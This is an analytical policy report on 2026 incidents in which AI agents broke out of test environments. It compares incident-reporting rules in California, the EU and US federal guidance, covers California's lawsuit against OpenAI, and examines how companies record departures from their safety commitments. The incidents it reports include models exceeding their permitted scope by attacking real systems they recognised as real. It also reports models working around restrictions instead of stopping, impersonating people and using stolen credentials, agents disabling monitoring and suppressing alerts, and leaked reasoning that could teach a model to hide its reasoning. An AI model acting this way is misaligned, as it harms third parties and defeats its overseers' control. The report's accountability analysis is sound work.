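Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. It identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The July report already contained some evidence of these problems, since one model had recognized that its target was real and kept attacking.

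The cause matters to other developers because an operational fault can be prevented by checking network settings, but if the models were also reckless, correct settings offer less protection than they appear to. A single report due 15 days after July 24 would have given California only the operational explanation, which is a good reason to require updates, as the EU's Code does.

Anthropic also explained in its August post why it had not noticed sooner. It had focused on monitoring its own staff's use of agents, and less on monitoring tests, especially those that partners ran. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts, after the fact.

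On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents, in which its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. They included the 20 visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. The September search had missed these cases, which shows that even a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts can miss a failure nobody has thought to look for.

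### Disclosures by Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

Meta disclosed a break-out similar to OpenAI's within days, according to Constantin's August article on SB 53. None of the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had triggered California's law. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure makes it easier for others to follow, or harder for them to keep quiet, but it does not show which.

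On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a failure of its own. During one of its hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, whereas in Anthropic's own cases the connection had been left open by mistake. This makes the institute's incident better evidence about the model.

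The case also makes it less clear who should report. The institute ran the test and had the logs, but it is not a frontier developer, so reporting laws aimed at developers do not apply to it. Anthropic made the model but did not control the environment. A developer's duty to report would work for outside tests only if the tester had to tell the developer promptly. Google's Gemini break-outs also happened during an outside lab's test, so such arrangements are not rare.

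### The Philadelphia tip and three ways to count 15 days

On July 18, one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic detected this in late September, told the police in early October and disclosed it publicly on October 9. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay unacceptable.

Hoefer observes that an episode like this has at least three clocks. Suppose that Anthropic detected the tip on September 25, that it decided on October 5 that this was a reportable incident, and that a law gave it 15 days to report.

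| The 15 days start when | Deadline | Was an early October report on time? |
|---|---|---|
| The incident occurs (July 18) | August 2 | No, it was about two months late |
| The company discovers it (September 25) | October 10 | Yes |
| The company classifies it as reportable (October 5) | October 20 | Yes, and a company that never classified it would have no deadline |

The same conduct can therefore be a serious violation or fully compliant. Under California's SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from discovery, but the law would not have applied here because the tip harmed nobody. Even if it had applied, it would have required a report to the Office of Emergency Services rather than to the police, who were the ones not informed.

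Counting the reporting deadline from the incident itself would punish companies for discovering old incidents, though it would also push them to watch their agents closely. Anthropic searched its transcripts in July and found break-ins from April. Under this rule, it would have been in violation as soon as it found them, so its lawyers would have had good reason to oppose the search.

Counting from classification is worse in another respect, because the company controls when the reporting period starts. New York's 72 hours can also start from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. On the dates supposed above, a report could then have been due by September 28.

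The reporting deadline should probably run from when a company discovers an incident, but this rewards companies that don't look for incidents. To counter this, the law could separately require developers to monitor their agents and to state in each report when the incident happened and when they found it. Officials could then see, for example, if one company typically takes three days to notice a problem and another takes three months.

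Detection took much longer than notification in several of these cases. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest April incident, then three days to contact the victims. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents nine days after the break-in began, and told Hugging Face the same day. A notification deadline that starts at discovery matters more when a company knows about an incident and waits to disclose it, as OpenAI did for a month after its agent breached the Australian statistics portal.

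### The cases under three sets of rules

In the table, "Official" marks what a government body has said or confirmed, or what a company has formally filed. Everything else is an interpretation of the published definitions and could be wrong. The last column is all interpretation because the federal agencies did not publish their definitions until October, after most of these events.

| Case | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | US federal guidance |
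|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warnings in May and June | Not reportable | Probably not reportable; at most a near miss | Control incident, since agents reached the internet without permission |
| Hugging Face | **Official:** below the threshold | **Official:** OpenAI notified the authorities; the Commission has made no finding. Probably a serious cybersecurity breach, unless the research exemption applies | Control incident, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face |
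| German wiki | Probably not reportable | **Official:** the Commission received a report. Doubtful as a serious incident, since no harm is known | Probably a control incident |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Not reportable | **Official:** the Commission is assessing Anthropic's replies. At least one may be a serious cybersecurity breach, unless the research exemption applies | Probably control incidents |
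| Visa applications | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Control incident or incidents |
| Philadelphia tip | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| Meta's break-out | Probably not reportable | Depends on the damage | Probably a control incident |
| UK institute's test | Probably not reportable | Depends on the damage, and on whether the research exemption applies | Probably a control incident |

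The federal definition covers nearly everything in the table, and California's covers none of it. The EU's rules fall in between, but most of the uncertainty about what they cover comes from the research exemption rather than the definition of a serious incident.

Anthropic's break-ins are the hardest to classify under the federal definition, which requires actions that nobody instructed. Anthropic had told its models to break into a target and had not told them where not to look. The models used an open connection, so they had no barrier to defeat. But the exercise was supposed to be a simulation, and the federal definition includes implicit limits. The case for calling it a control incident is strongest for the model that kept going after recognizing that the systems belonged to a real company.

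Harm-based definitions can also cover a break-out once an agent has taken something. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a malfunction that "directly caused" unauthorized access to real systems. That wording fits the OECD's definition of an incident better than its definition of a hazard. The entry carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

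### Which views the cases support

The Hugging Face case is the best evidence for requiring reports of near misses and other harmless events. If a law had required developers to report within 15 days whenever an agent reached the internet from an environment meant to be offline, OpenAI's report would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in. Even if officials had done nothing with it, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it and somebody senior would have had to approve it, so the leaders who handled the July incident might have known what their colleagues had seen in May.

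The case also supports independent investigation. METR's work was useful and fast, and OpenAI arranged it although no law required it to. But a law could let investigators examine the questions that OpenAI kept out of scope, above all why the company missed its own warnings.

Anthropic's July report is the best example for supporters of voluntary disclosure. No law required the search, and Anthropic told the victims, who knew nothing, within days. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's announcement, which also shows how quickly a public disclosure can spread a lesson between competitors. However, OpenAI made that announcement only after Hugging Face had gone public, so Anthropic might not have searched when it did if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

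The German wiki and the Australian breach are evidence against relying on goodwill, because in both cases OpenAI knew for weeks before it told the people who needed to know. The Philadelphia tip is weaker evidence, because Anthropic seems to have been slow to detect it rather than reluctant to disclose it. That case supports better monitoring under any of the four views.

Narrow legal reporting duties had a mixed record in 2026. California's apparently produced no reports about any of these cases. That is defensible, since the law is meant for catastrophes and none occurred, but it also means the law can't be expected to give early warning of one. Europe's rules did better. OpenAI notified the authorities about two cases that it arguably didn't have to report, perhaps because the Commission could fine it for staying silent. An unclear legal duty may encourage companies to report when in doubt,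 although the same uncertainty is now helping them contest the investigation.

The visa applications give some support to government guidance, since only the federal definition clearly covers them. They also support mandatory reporting of harmless events. The choice between guidance and mandatory reporting depends on whether companies would keep disclosing such events voluntarily, and one company's disclosure isn't enough to tell.

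The 2026 incidents provide little direct evidence about confidential, no-blame reporting. OpenAI's staff saw important signs that didn't reach the right leaders, as happened with warnings about the relief valves at Babcock & Wilcox. But nothing published suggests that OpenAI's staff kept quiet out of fear, so protection from blame might have made no difference. The UK institute's report on its own test is slightly closer to no-blame reporting because the institute has no product to protect, but publishing what models do in tests is a large part of its job.

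All these judgments rest on incidents that somebody disclosed, which favours voluntary reporting over confidential systems. An incident that a company discloses looks like a success for voluntary reporting, while a failure to disclose usually goes unnoticed. The failure in the German wiki case came to light only because outside researchers happened to find the site. The successes of a confidential system would also rarely become public.

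For the same reason, nobody can calculate how often agents break out. Anthropic's July review found one incident for every 47,000 test runs it checked, while its September search found one for every 120 million transcripts. Both figures are correct, but the first comes from the runs most likely to go wrong and the second includes a lot of ordinary work. Neither measures the rate at developers that haven't searched.

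## Whether legal liability discourages candid reports

Developers may have legal reasons not to search for incidents, or not to describe them fully. A candid report can show what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer points out that these details help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when.

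Near-miss reports are especially risky for companies. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm it caused, and a report of one break-out helps show that it could have foreseen the next. If OpenAI had reported its early warnings and the Hugging Face break-in had happened anyway, the report would have been strong evidence against it.

The four views of reporting differ most on this problem, because they disagree about how far the authorities should be able to punish a company for what it reports.

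### What the reporting laws protect

No broad US law requires developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A company that discloses such behaviour therefore takes on a legal risk it could often have avoided by staying silent.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a lawyer or journalist can't get one by asking the state for it. But the reporting section, in Counsel Stack's copy, does not bar the use of a report as evidence in court. The attorney general may pass reports on to other agencies and can also sue the company. Even with the exemption, private plaintiffs can demand the company's own logs and messages through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial.

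The exemption may not cover voluntary reports of lesser events either, because it refers to reports of a "critical safety incident". A company that told OES about a near miss might need another legal ground to keep the report from the public.

SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report also applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception gives companies some protection if early findings they publish turn out to be wrong, but it offers no defence under other laws.

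In the EU, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The firm compares the principle to EU data protection law, where reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. Officials can still investigate the facts in a report, just as the AI Office sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic after they had volunteered documents. Companies that follow the Code of Practice must also keep their incident records for at least five years, so the evidence should still exist if someone sues later.

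### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. State officials had already concluded that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two much broader statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law.

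Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. By his account, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the legal claims. The state argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law in three ways:

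- by creating a public nuisance
- by deceiving people, both through misleading statements about safety and through agents that used impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to get into other companies' systems
- by acting unfairly, in that it developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

The nuisance claim also does not depend on the other claims. The state argues that the break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's practices endanger Californians with internet-connected devices.

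Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it gained unfairly and give up the resulting profits. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents in testing, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million customers who had each read a misleading promise about safety. A company deciding how much to disclose can't know which way a court would count.

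Vinyas notes that most of the other states' earlier suits against OpenAI focused on ChatGPT users who had been deceived. California's suit treats the owners of the hacked systems and the general public as the victims. Some of the other states have asked for more specific remedies, including mandatory incident disclosure and a halt to new models until third parties have verified the safeguards.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said most of the cases OpenAI had identified were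 low in severity and had little or no impact (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). No court had ruled on the state's allegations by mid-November.

### OpenAI's disclosures as evidence

The suit draws partly on the attorney general's own investigation, but some of its most striking facts came from OpenAI.

| What OpenAI disclosed | How the state uses it |
|---|---|
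| Warnings over nearly a decade about AI-powered cyberattacks | To argue that OpenAI knew of the danger |
| Public assurances that it monitors its models and tests them in secure environments | To argue that OpenAI misled customers and the public |
| An admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | To argue that the Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated failure |
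| A report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | To argue that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive |

OpenAI chose to publish the October report, but it gave the figure of 80 to an office that was already investigating the company and had served a subpoena in September. The October report is therefore the better example of a company volunteering candid information that a state later used against it.

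California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. Vinyas considers the allegation damning if true, because OpenAI has publicly stressed the importance of transparency.

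The suit could lead other companies to disclose either more or less. If the state wins mainly because of what OpenAI published about its failures, other companies' lawyers will probably advise them to publish less. If it wins because OpenAI misled people or withheld information, disclosing more may be safer. Companies could also make fewer public promises about safety, since deception is harder to prove against a company that has made none.

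OpenAI faces other legal threats over the same conduct. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued the company under California's computer crime law, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies over risks to consumers' digital security. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. If one agency promised not to penalize OpenAI, the company would still be exposed to lawsuits and to action by other agencies.

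### Designs for a safe harbor

Governments can protect a company that reports in several ways, and the stronger kinds of protection cost victims more.

| Protection | Effect for the company | What a victim can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The public cannot get the report from the government | Sue, and demand the company's own records |
| A bar on using the report as evidence | Courts and agencies cannot rely on the report itself | Sue, and prove the same facts from other records |
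| A waiver of penalties | The regulator does not fine the company for what it reported | Sue for damages |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Nobody can sue over the reported incident | Nothing, unless the law provides compensation in another way |

The 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacks the rule needed to implement it, uses the second kind. It keeps required reports, and records made solely to prepare them, out of evidence in court. It also generally stops federal, state and local agencies from using information they got only from these reports to take action against the company. But a company can't protect its ordinary logs by attaching them to a report. An AI law could copy these provisions without leaving victims much worse off than if the company had said nothing.

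The safe harbors that GovAI wants to pilot would operate within a system of mandatory reporting. The White House task force's advice, which covers voluntary reports, is closer to taking effect. According to Emergent, officials at the November meeting urged agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability, possibly for longer than the initial 12 months. The FTC chair's attendance matters because the agency had earlier signalled that it might take legal action over the safety of AI products. But the advice does not restrain states or private plaintiffs, and California sued OpenAI within days of the meeting.

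Emergent's account mentions no exclusion for reckless companies or late reports. Aviation's waiver excludes deliberate violations and requires a report within 10 days. Without such limits, an AI safe harbor could protect a company that knowingly ran a dangerous test, or one that reported an incident only after a journalist asked about it.

Recklessness would be difficult to judge in the OpenAI case. OpenAI could present its decisions to continue the hacking tests in June and resume them in July as honest mistakes, while Bonta says the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight. If a company must wait years for a court to decide whether it was reckless, a safe harbor gives it little reason to be candid now. It would be easier to exclude specific acts from the safe harbor, such as falsifying logs, switching off a required monitor, or running a test that a safety officer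 had ordered staff to stop.

A safe harbor might cover only companies that report a problem before anyone else discovers it. That would have excluded OpenAI, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, so OpenAI's notice four days later still gave it important information. Allowing companies a few days to report after they discover their own involvement would preserve the incentive to give such notice.

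### Evidence that fear suppresses reports

Aviation's experience suggests that fear keeps some individuals from reporting. The study of US data-breach laws that Wei and Heim cite is more directly about companies, and they seem to avoid reporting when a loophole allows it. However, they may have been trying to avoid bad publicity or the cost of notifying customers as much as lawsuits. The study also measured consumer complaints rather than how candid the companies were.

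Without any legal immunity, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters after the change, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. This suggests that candour can be less expensive than lawyers fear, at least when it comes with an offer of compensation. But the study covered one health system and had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years.

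Many US states have instead passed laws that keep doctors' apologies out of evidence. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi analysed eight years of malpractice claims in one medical specialty. The laws made lawsuits more likely for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery and had no substantial effect for surgeons. One explanation is that patients learn from an apology that they have a case and can then find other evidence. AI companies could also face more lawsuits if a law protected only their reports. The study did not measure whether doctors became more open about their mistakes, and greater openness is the aim of an AI safe harbor.

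OpenAI's conduct is also evidence, though from only one company. It published its report on agents disabling monitoring after the attorney general had opened an investigation, so the threat of liability did not stop it from admitting a serious weakness. If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, however, OpenAI was much less forthcoming with detailed records. Liability may discourage companies less from disclosing an incident than from explaining who knew about it and when, which is the information investigators need most.

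### Prevention and compensation

The argument against safe harbors is that liability gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. A company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do will spend more on containing them. If it could escape all liability by filing a prompt report, it might find it cheaper to report break-outs than to prevent them. Bonta argues that AI companies, rather than the public, should bear the cost of making their experiments safe.

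This concern is stronger in the United States because the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Broad immunity would remove much of the legal pressure that was supposed to replace regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays when AI agents do damage.

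Victims' existing rights may be weaker than this argument assumes. Stanciuc reports that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents at all. Computer crime laws generally require someone to have broken in knowingly, and no person at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Victims also can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about, and the victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

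A safe harbor could therefore leave some victims better off if it required the company to notify them. They could then secure their systems and sue, even if they couldn't use the company's report to the government in court. The best compromise is probably to keep reports out of evidence and waive fines for failures that a company reports promptly, while leaving victims free to sue. Companies that concealed incidents or failed to make promised repairs would still be fined. Candid reporting would still carry some legal risk, but full immunity would leave victims uncompensated so that others could learn from the incidents.

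### How to test the effect on AI companies

If agencies adopt the task force's 12-month relief, it could show whether liability is what keeps companies from reporting candidly, though counting reports would not be enough to tell.

Comparing what a company tells different authorities about the same incident would be more informative. Suppose several developers each report an incident both to a federal agency that has promised not to penalize them and to the EU's AI Office, which can seek fines. If both authorities ask the same questions but the developers regularly disclose missed alerts and earlier warnings only to the federal agency, fear of liability is probably making them less candid. If the reports match, the main obstacle is probably something else, such as poor detection or fear of bad publicity.

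Incidents that companies don't report at all need a different test. Officials could take the incidents that victims and outside researchers discover and check how many the developer had already reported in confidence. Suppose the developer had reported 8 of 20 such incidents before the relief began and 15 of 20 afterwards. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40, though companies might also have improved their monitoring. Officials would then need to check whether the companies that received protection repeated the failures they had reported. If they did so more often than companies without protection, the relief would have made companies more candid but worse at preventing incidents.

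## How companies record departures from their own safety commitments

A departure is any instance in which a company's conduct differs from its published safety commitments. Companies can be as reluctant to admit a departure as they are to report a break-out. A departure rarely has a victim who could raise the alarm the way Hugging Face did in July, so outsiders mostly depend on the company to record it.

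### Five forms of departure

The simplest departure from a safety commitment is a missed requirement, such as a test that a company runs late, runs badly or skips. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that the company finished some tests of its models three days late. On its policy page, Anthropic also reported that some tests omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

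A much larger lapse came to light in August 2026. Anthropic uses AI filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests.

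Anthropic's policy at the time allowed weaker filters for sufficiently trusted users if access controls and monitoring compensated for them. But many of the vendors that supplied the contractors screened them poorly, and reviewers had no logs to review, so the arrangement seems to have met neither condition.

In an approved exception, someone with authority knowingly permits the company to break a rule in one case while the rule stays in force. No frontier developer seems to have published an example. Companies may grant none, keep them private, or find it easier to amend the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a procedure for something close to an exception. If the company decides to proceed largely because competitors would impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report that justifies the decision.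 Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report themselves.

A company can also reinterpret the existing text of a commitment. Such departures are the hardest to detect from outside because the published words stay the same. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. The company later used different tasks, which it considered better, without amending the policy. In 2024 it conceded that the wording "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter who reread the original text found it "a bit confusing".

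Companies sometimes amend a commitment just before it falls due. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the third of its "AI Safety Levels", so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

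According to the changelog, the main weapons danger came from many users reaching an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause that. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people thought the standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorized access to the weights. He calls that level of protection unrealistic in the time available. If that reading of the old text was correct, the amendment probably kept Anthropic from missing its own standard.

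The last form is removing a commitment and giving notice only where few readers would look. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to the next level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without publishing them. The policy's main version history did not flag the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it, and the policy's changelog for March 2025 says that Anthropic had "decided not to maintain" the commitment.

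When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it limited its promise to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models to only those models whose weights it planned to release. OpenAI's own list of changes did not mention this, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed it.

### Where the records appear

Changelogs are the easiest records to find. Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online, with redlines (copies that mark every change) for versions 3.1 to 3.4. The list shows no redline for version 3.0, the most important revision, and the policy's own changelog covers it in two sentences and a link. A table of old commitments and their replacements would have helped, since a redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, provides much of that comparison.

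Companies record changes to their promises in changelogs, but lapses are more likely to appear in documents about models. System cards, the safety documents released with new models, can contain both lapses and new promises. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, it committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The commitment was not in Anthropic's main policy, so anyone who checked the company against that policy alone would have missed it.

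Since February 2026, Anthropic has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must cover "noteworthy cases" in which the company's safeguards differed from those it described in the previous report. The contractor lapse appeared in the August edition, about four months after the company turned the filters on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes changes to the policy since the previous report, including two revised danger thresholds.

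In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026), once sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, now welcomes them because they contain embarrassing information that the company did not have to disclose. For example, in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's private reasoning leaked into the process that scored its answers. Such leaks can teach a model to hide its reasoning from the people who monitor it. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all sources of leakage, but then found more. The August report also retroactively raised one of February's risk ratings from "very low" to "low".

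The wording of Anthropic's policy makes Risk Reports not well suited to identifying broken commitments. The company promises to keep its practices in line with what it described, or else to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", so it keeps its promise if it changes a safeguard and reports the change. This rule encourages disclosure, but Anthropic could report many deviations and still comply fully. The company also decides which cases are noteworthy.

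Anthropic keeps a clearer record for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or changed, so readers can compare the result with the original goal without searching through old PDFs. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of January 1, 2027, was to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The archive gives October 6, 2026 as the completion date.

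Other records, such as the minutes of Anthropic's board, are private. The minutes might show who knew about a departure from a safety commitment and who accepted it, but outsiders would normally see them only through a lawsuit or an investigation.

Securities filings are public, and companies that sell shares can face liability if their filings mislead investors. But the filings are meant to tell investors about matters that could affect the company's value. A three-day delay in testing would almost certainly not count as such a matter, though a departure that could halt a major product might.

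### What the law requires

California's SB 53 turned some of these voluntary practices into legal requirements in January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework.

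The company must also follow its framework. Kodama and Chen describe the framework's commitments as legally binding, since breaking one can lead to SB 53's $1 million penalty.

The law does not require a company to publish its departures from its own safety framework. A company that skips a promised test has violated its framework, and if it then claims to have run the test, it has probably committed a second violation. The state may never learn of the skipped test without a whistleblower or an investigation.

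The 30-day rule also allows a company to act on a policy change before disclosing it. A developer that drops a testing requirement on June 1 and releases a model without the test on June 10 can wait until July 1 to publish the change and its reasons. Anthropic's policy is stricter, since the company promises to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect.

Whether a company can be penalized for breaking a commitment may also depend on which document counts as its framework. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it meets its obligations under SB 53 and similar laws through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If California treats only the Frontier Compliance Framework as binding, Anthropic could break a promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without risking the penalty for breaching a framework. Falsely claiming to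 have kept that promise could still be illegal, because SB 53 separately bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a record of departures. Companies that have signed it must keep a changelog of their safety framework that gives each version's number and date and explains how and why they changed it. They must give the AI Office unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it. They must also assess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think something has materially undermined it or their adherence to it. Each assessment must list any instances since the last one in which they did not follow the framework, and give the reasons.

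California therefore requires companies to explain changes publicly, while the EU requires them to document lapses as well as changes but not to publish the assessment. Combining the two would give outsiders a much fuller record. A weakness of both systems is that a vague framework is easier to obey. A company that runs a test three days late can be caught if it promised to test every three months, but probably not if it promised to test "regularly".

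### The three-day delay as a worked record

Anthropic's October 2024 disclosure is a useful test of what a good record should contain, because the lapse was small and the company had little reason to hide anything. The first version of its policy, which took effect in September 2023, committed Anthropic to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The three-month schedule matters because a model can become more capable after its main training, as staff refine it or give it new tools.

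| Field | What Anthropic disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and version | A three-month interval between evaluations, in the previous policy | The exact wording, which readers had to find in version 1.0 |
| What happened | The most recent evaluations finished three days late | The dates and the model |
| Who found it | The company, in its first review of its own compliance | Who did the review, and when they found the delay |
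| Who approved it | Nothing | Whether anyone approved the delay, and if so, who |
| Effect on risk | "Minimal"; the extra days improved the tests, and the results were still far enough from the danger thresholds | Any outside check of this judgment |
| Correction | A clearer definition of the interval, an extension to six months, and a plan to track compliance better | Who would be responsible for the tracking |
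| Publication date | October 15, 2024 | How long after the delay, or its discovery, this was |

Only one field is completely empty, and it would show whether Anthropic chose to miss the deadline or overlooked it. Anthropic explained that the delay let its teams refine their methods, which is consistent with both. A manager may have decided that better tests justified the delay, which would make it an approved exception and suggest that the company managed its commitments deliberately. Or nobody may have noticed the deadline until it had passed, which would make the better tests an unplanned benefit and suggest that the company had lost track of its commitments. Anthropic's conclusion that it needed to improve its process for tracking compliance is weak evidence for the second explanation.

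The dates also matter because they show whether a company's system for catching missed deadlines works. The system works if the company notices a missed deadline within a week, even if it waits for a convenient moment to publish, but not if the company finds out months later in an annual review. The 2024 disclosure is consistent with either case.

How a company corrects a lapse deserves as much attention as the lapse itself. Anthropic listed four shortfalls in 2024, and its stated remedy for three of them was at least partly to change the policy. For the fourth, missing testing techniques, it described only a change in practice. One policy change lengthened the three-month testing interval, and under the new interval the same three-day delay would not have been a departure. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for this change, since it found that the three-month schedule led teams to test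 often instead of testing well. But *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the new commitment was also weaker because it asked for "routine" tests, and recommends a firm promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

A company could add a field to its records for whether the conduct would still count as a departure under the corrected policy. If the answer is usually no, the company is mostly solving its compliance problems by lowering its requirements. One such case is weak evidence of this, but a pattern over several years would be stronger evidence.

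The August 2026 disclosure about contractors is a better record. It gives the start and end dates, the number of people and exchanges, and the technical cause. Anthropic also had a model screen every message sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. These figures let readers judge the effect on risk for themselves, which the word "minimal" did not.

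### Version 3 and the end of the pause commitment

The most disputed change to any company's framework came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic published version 3 of its policy and dropped the language in which it had publicly pledged not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many readers had taken this pledge, repeated in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), to mean that the company would pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind.

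In its place, Anthropic divided its safeguards into two groups. It promises to carry out the first group regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second group contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It will still delay development if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if every competitor with such models has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In either case, it would have to be confident about what its competitors were doing.

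Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also found that no single company could implement some of the stricter safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organization RAND that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

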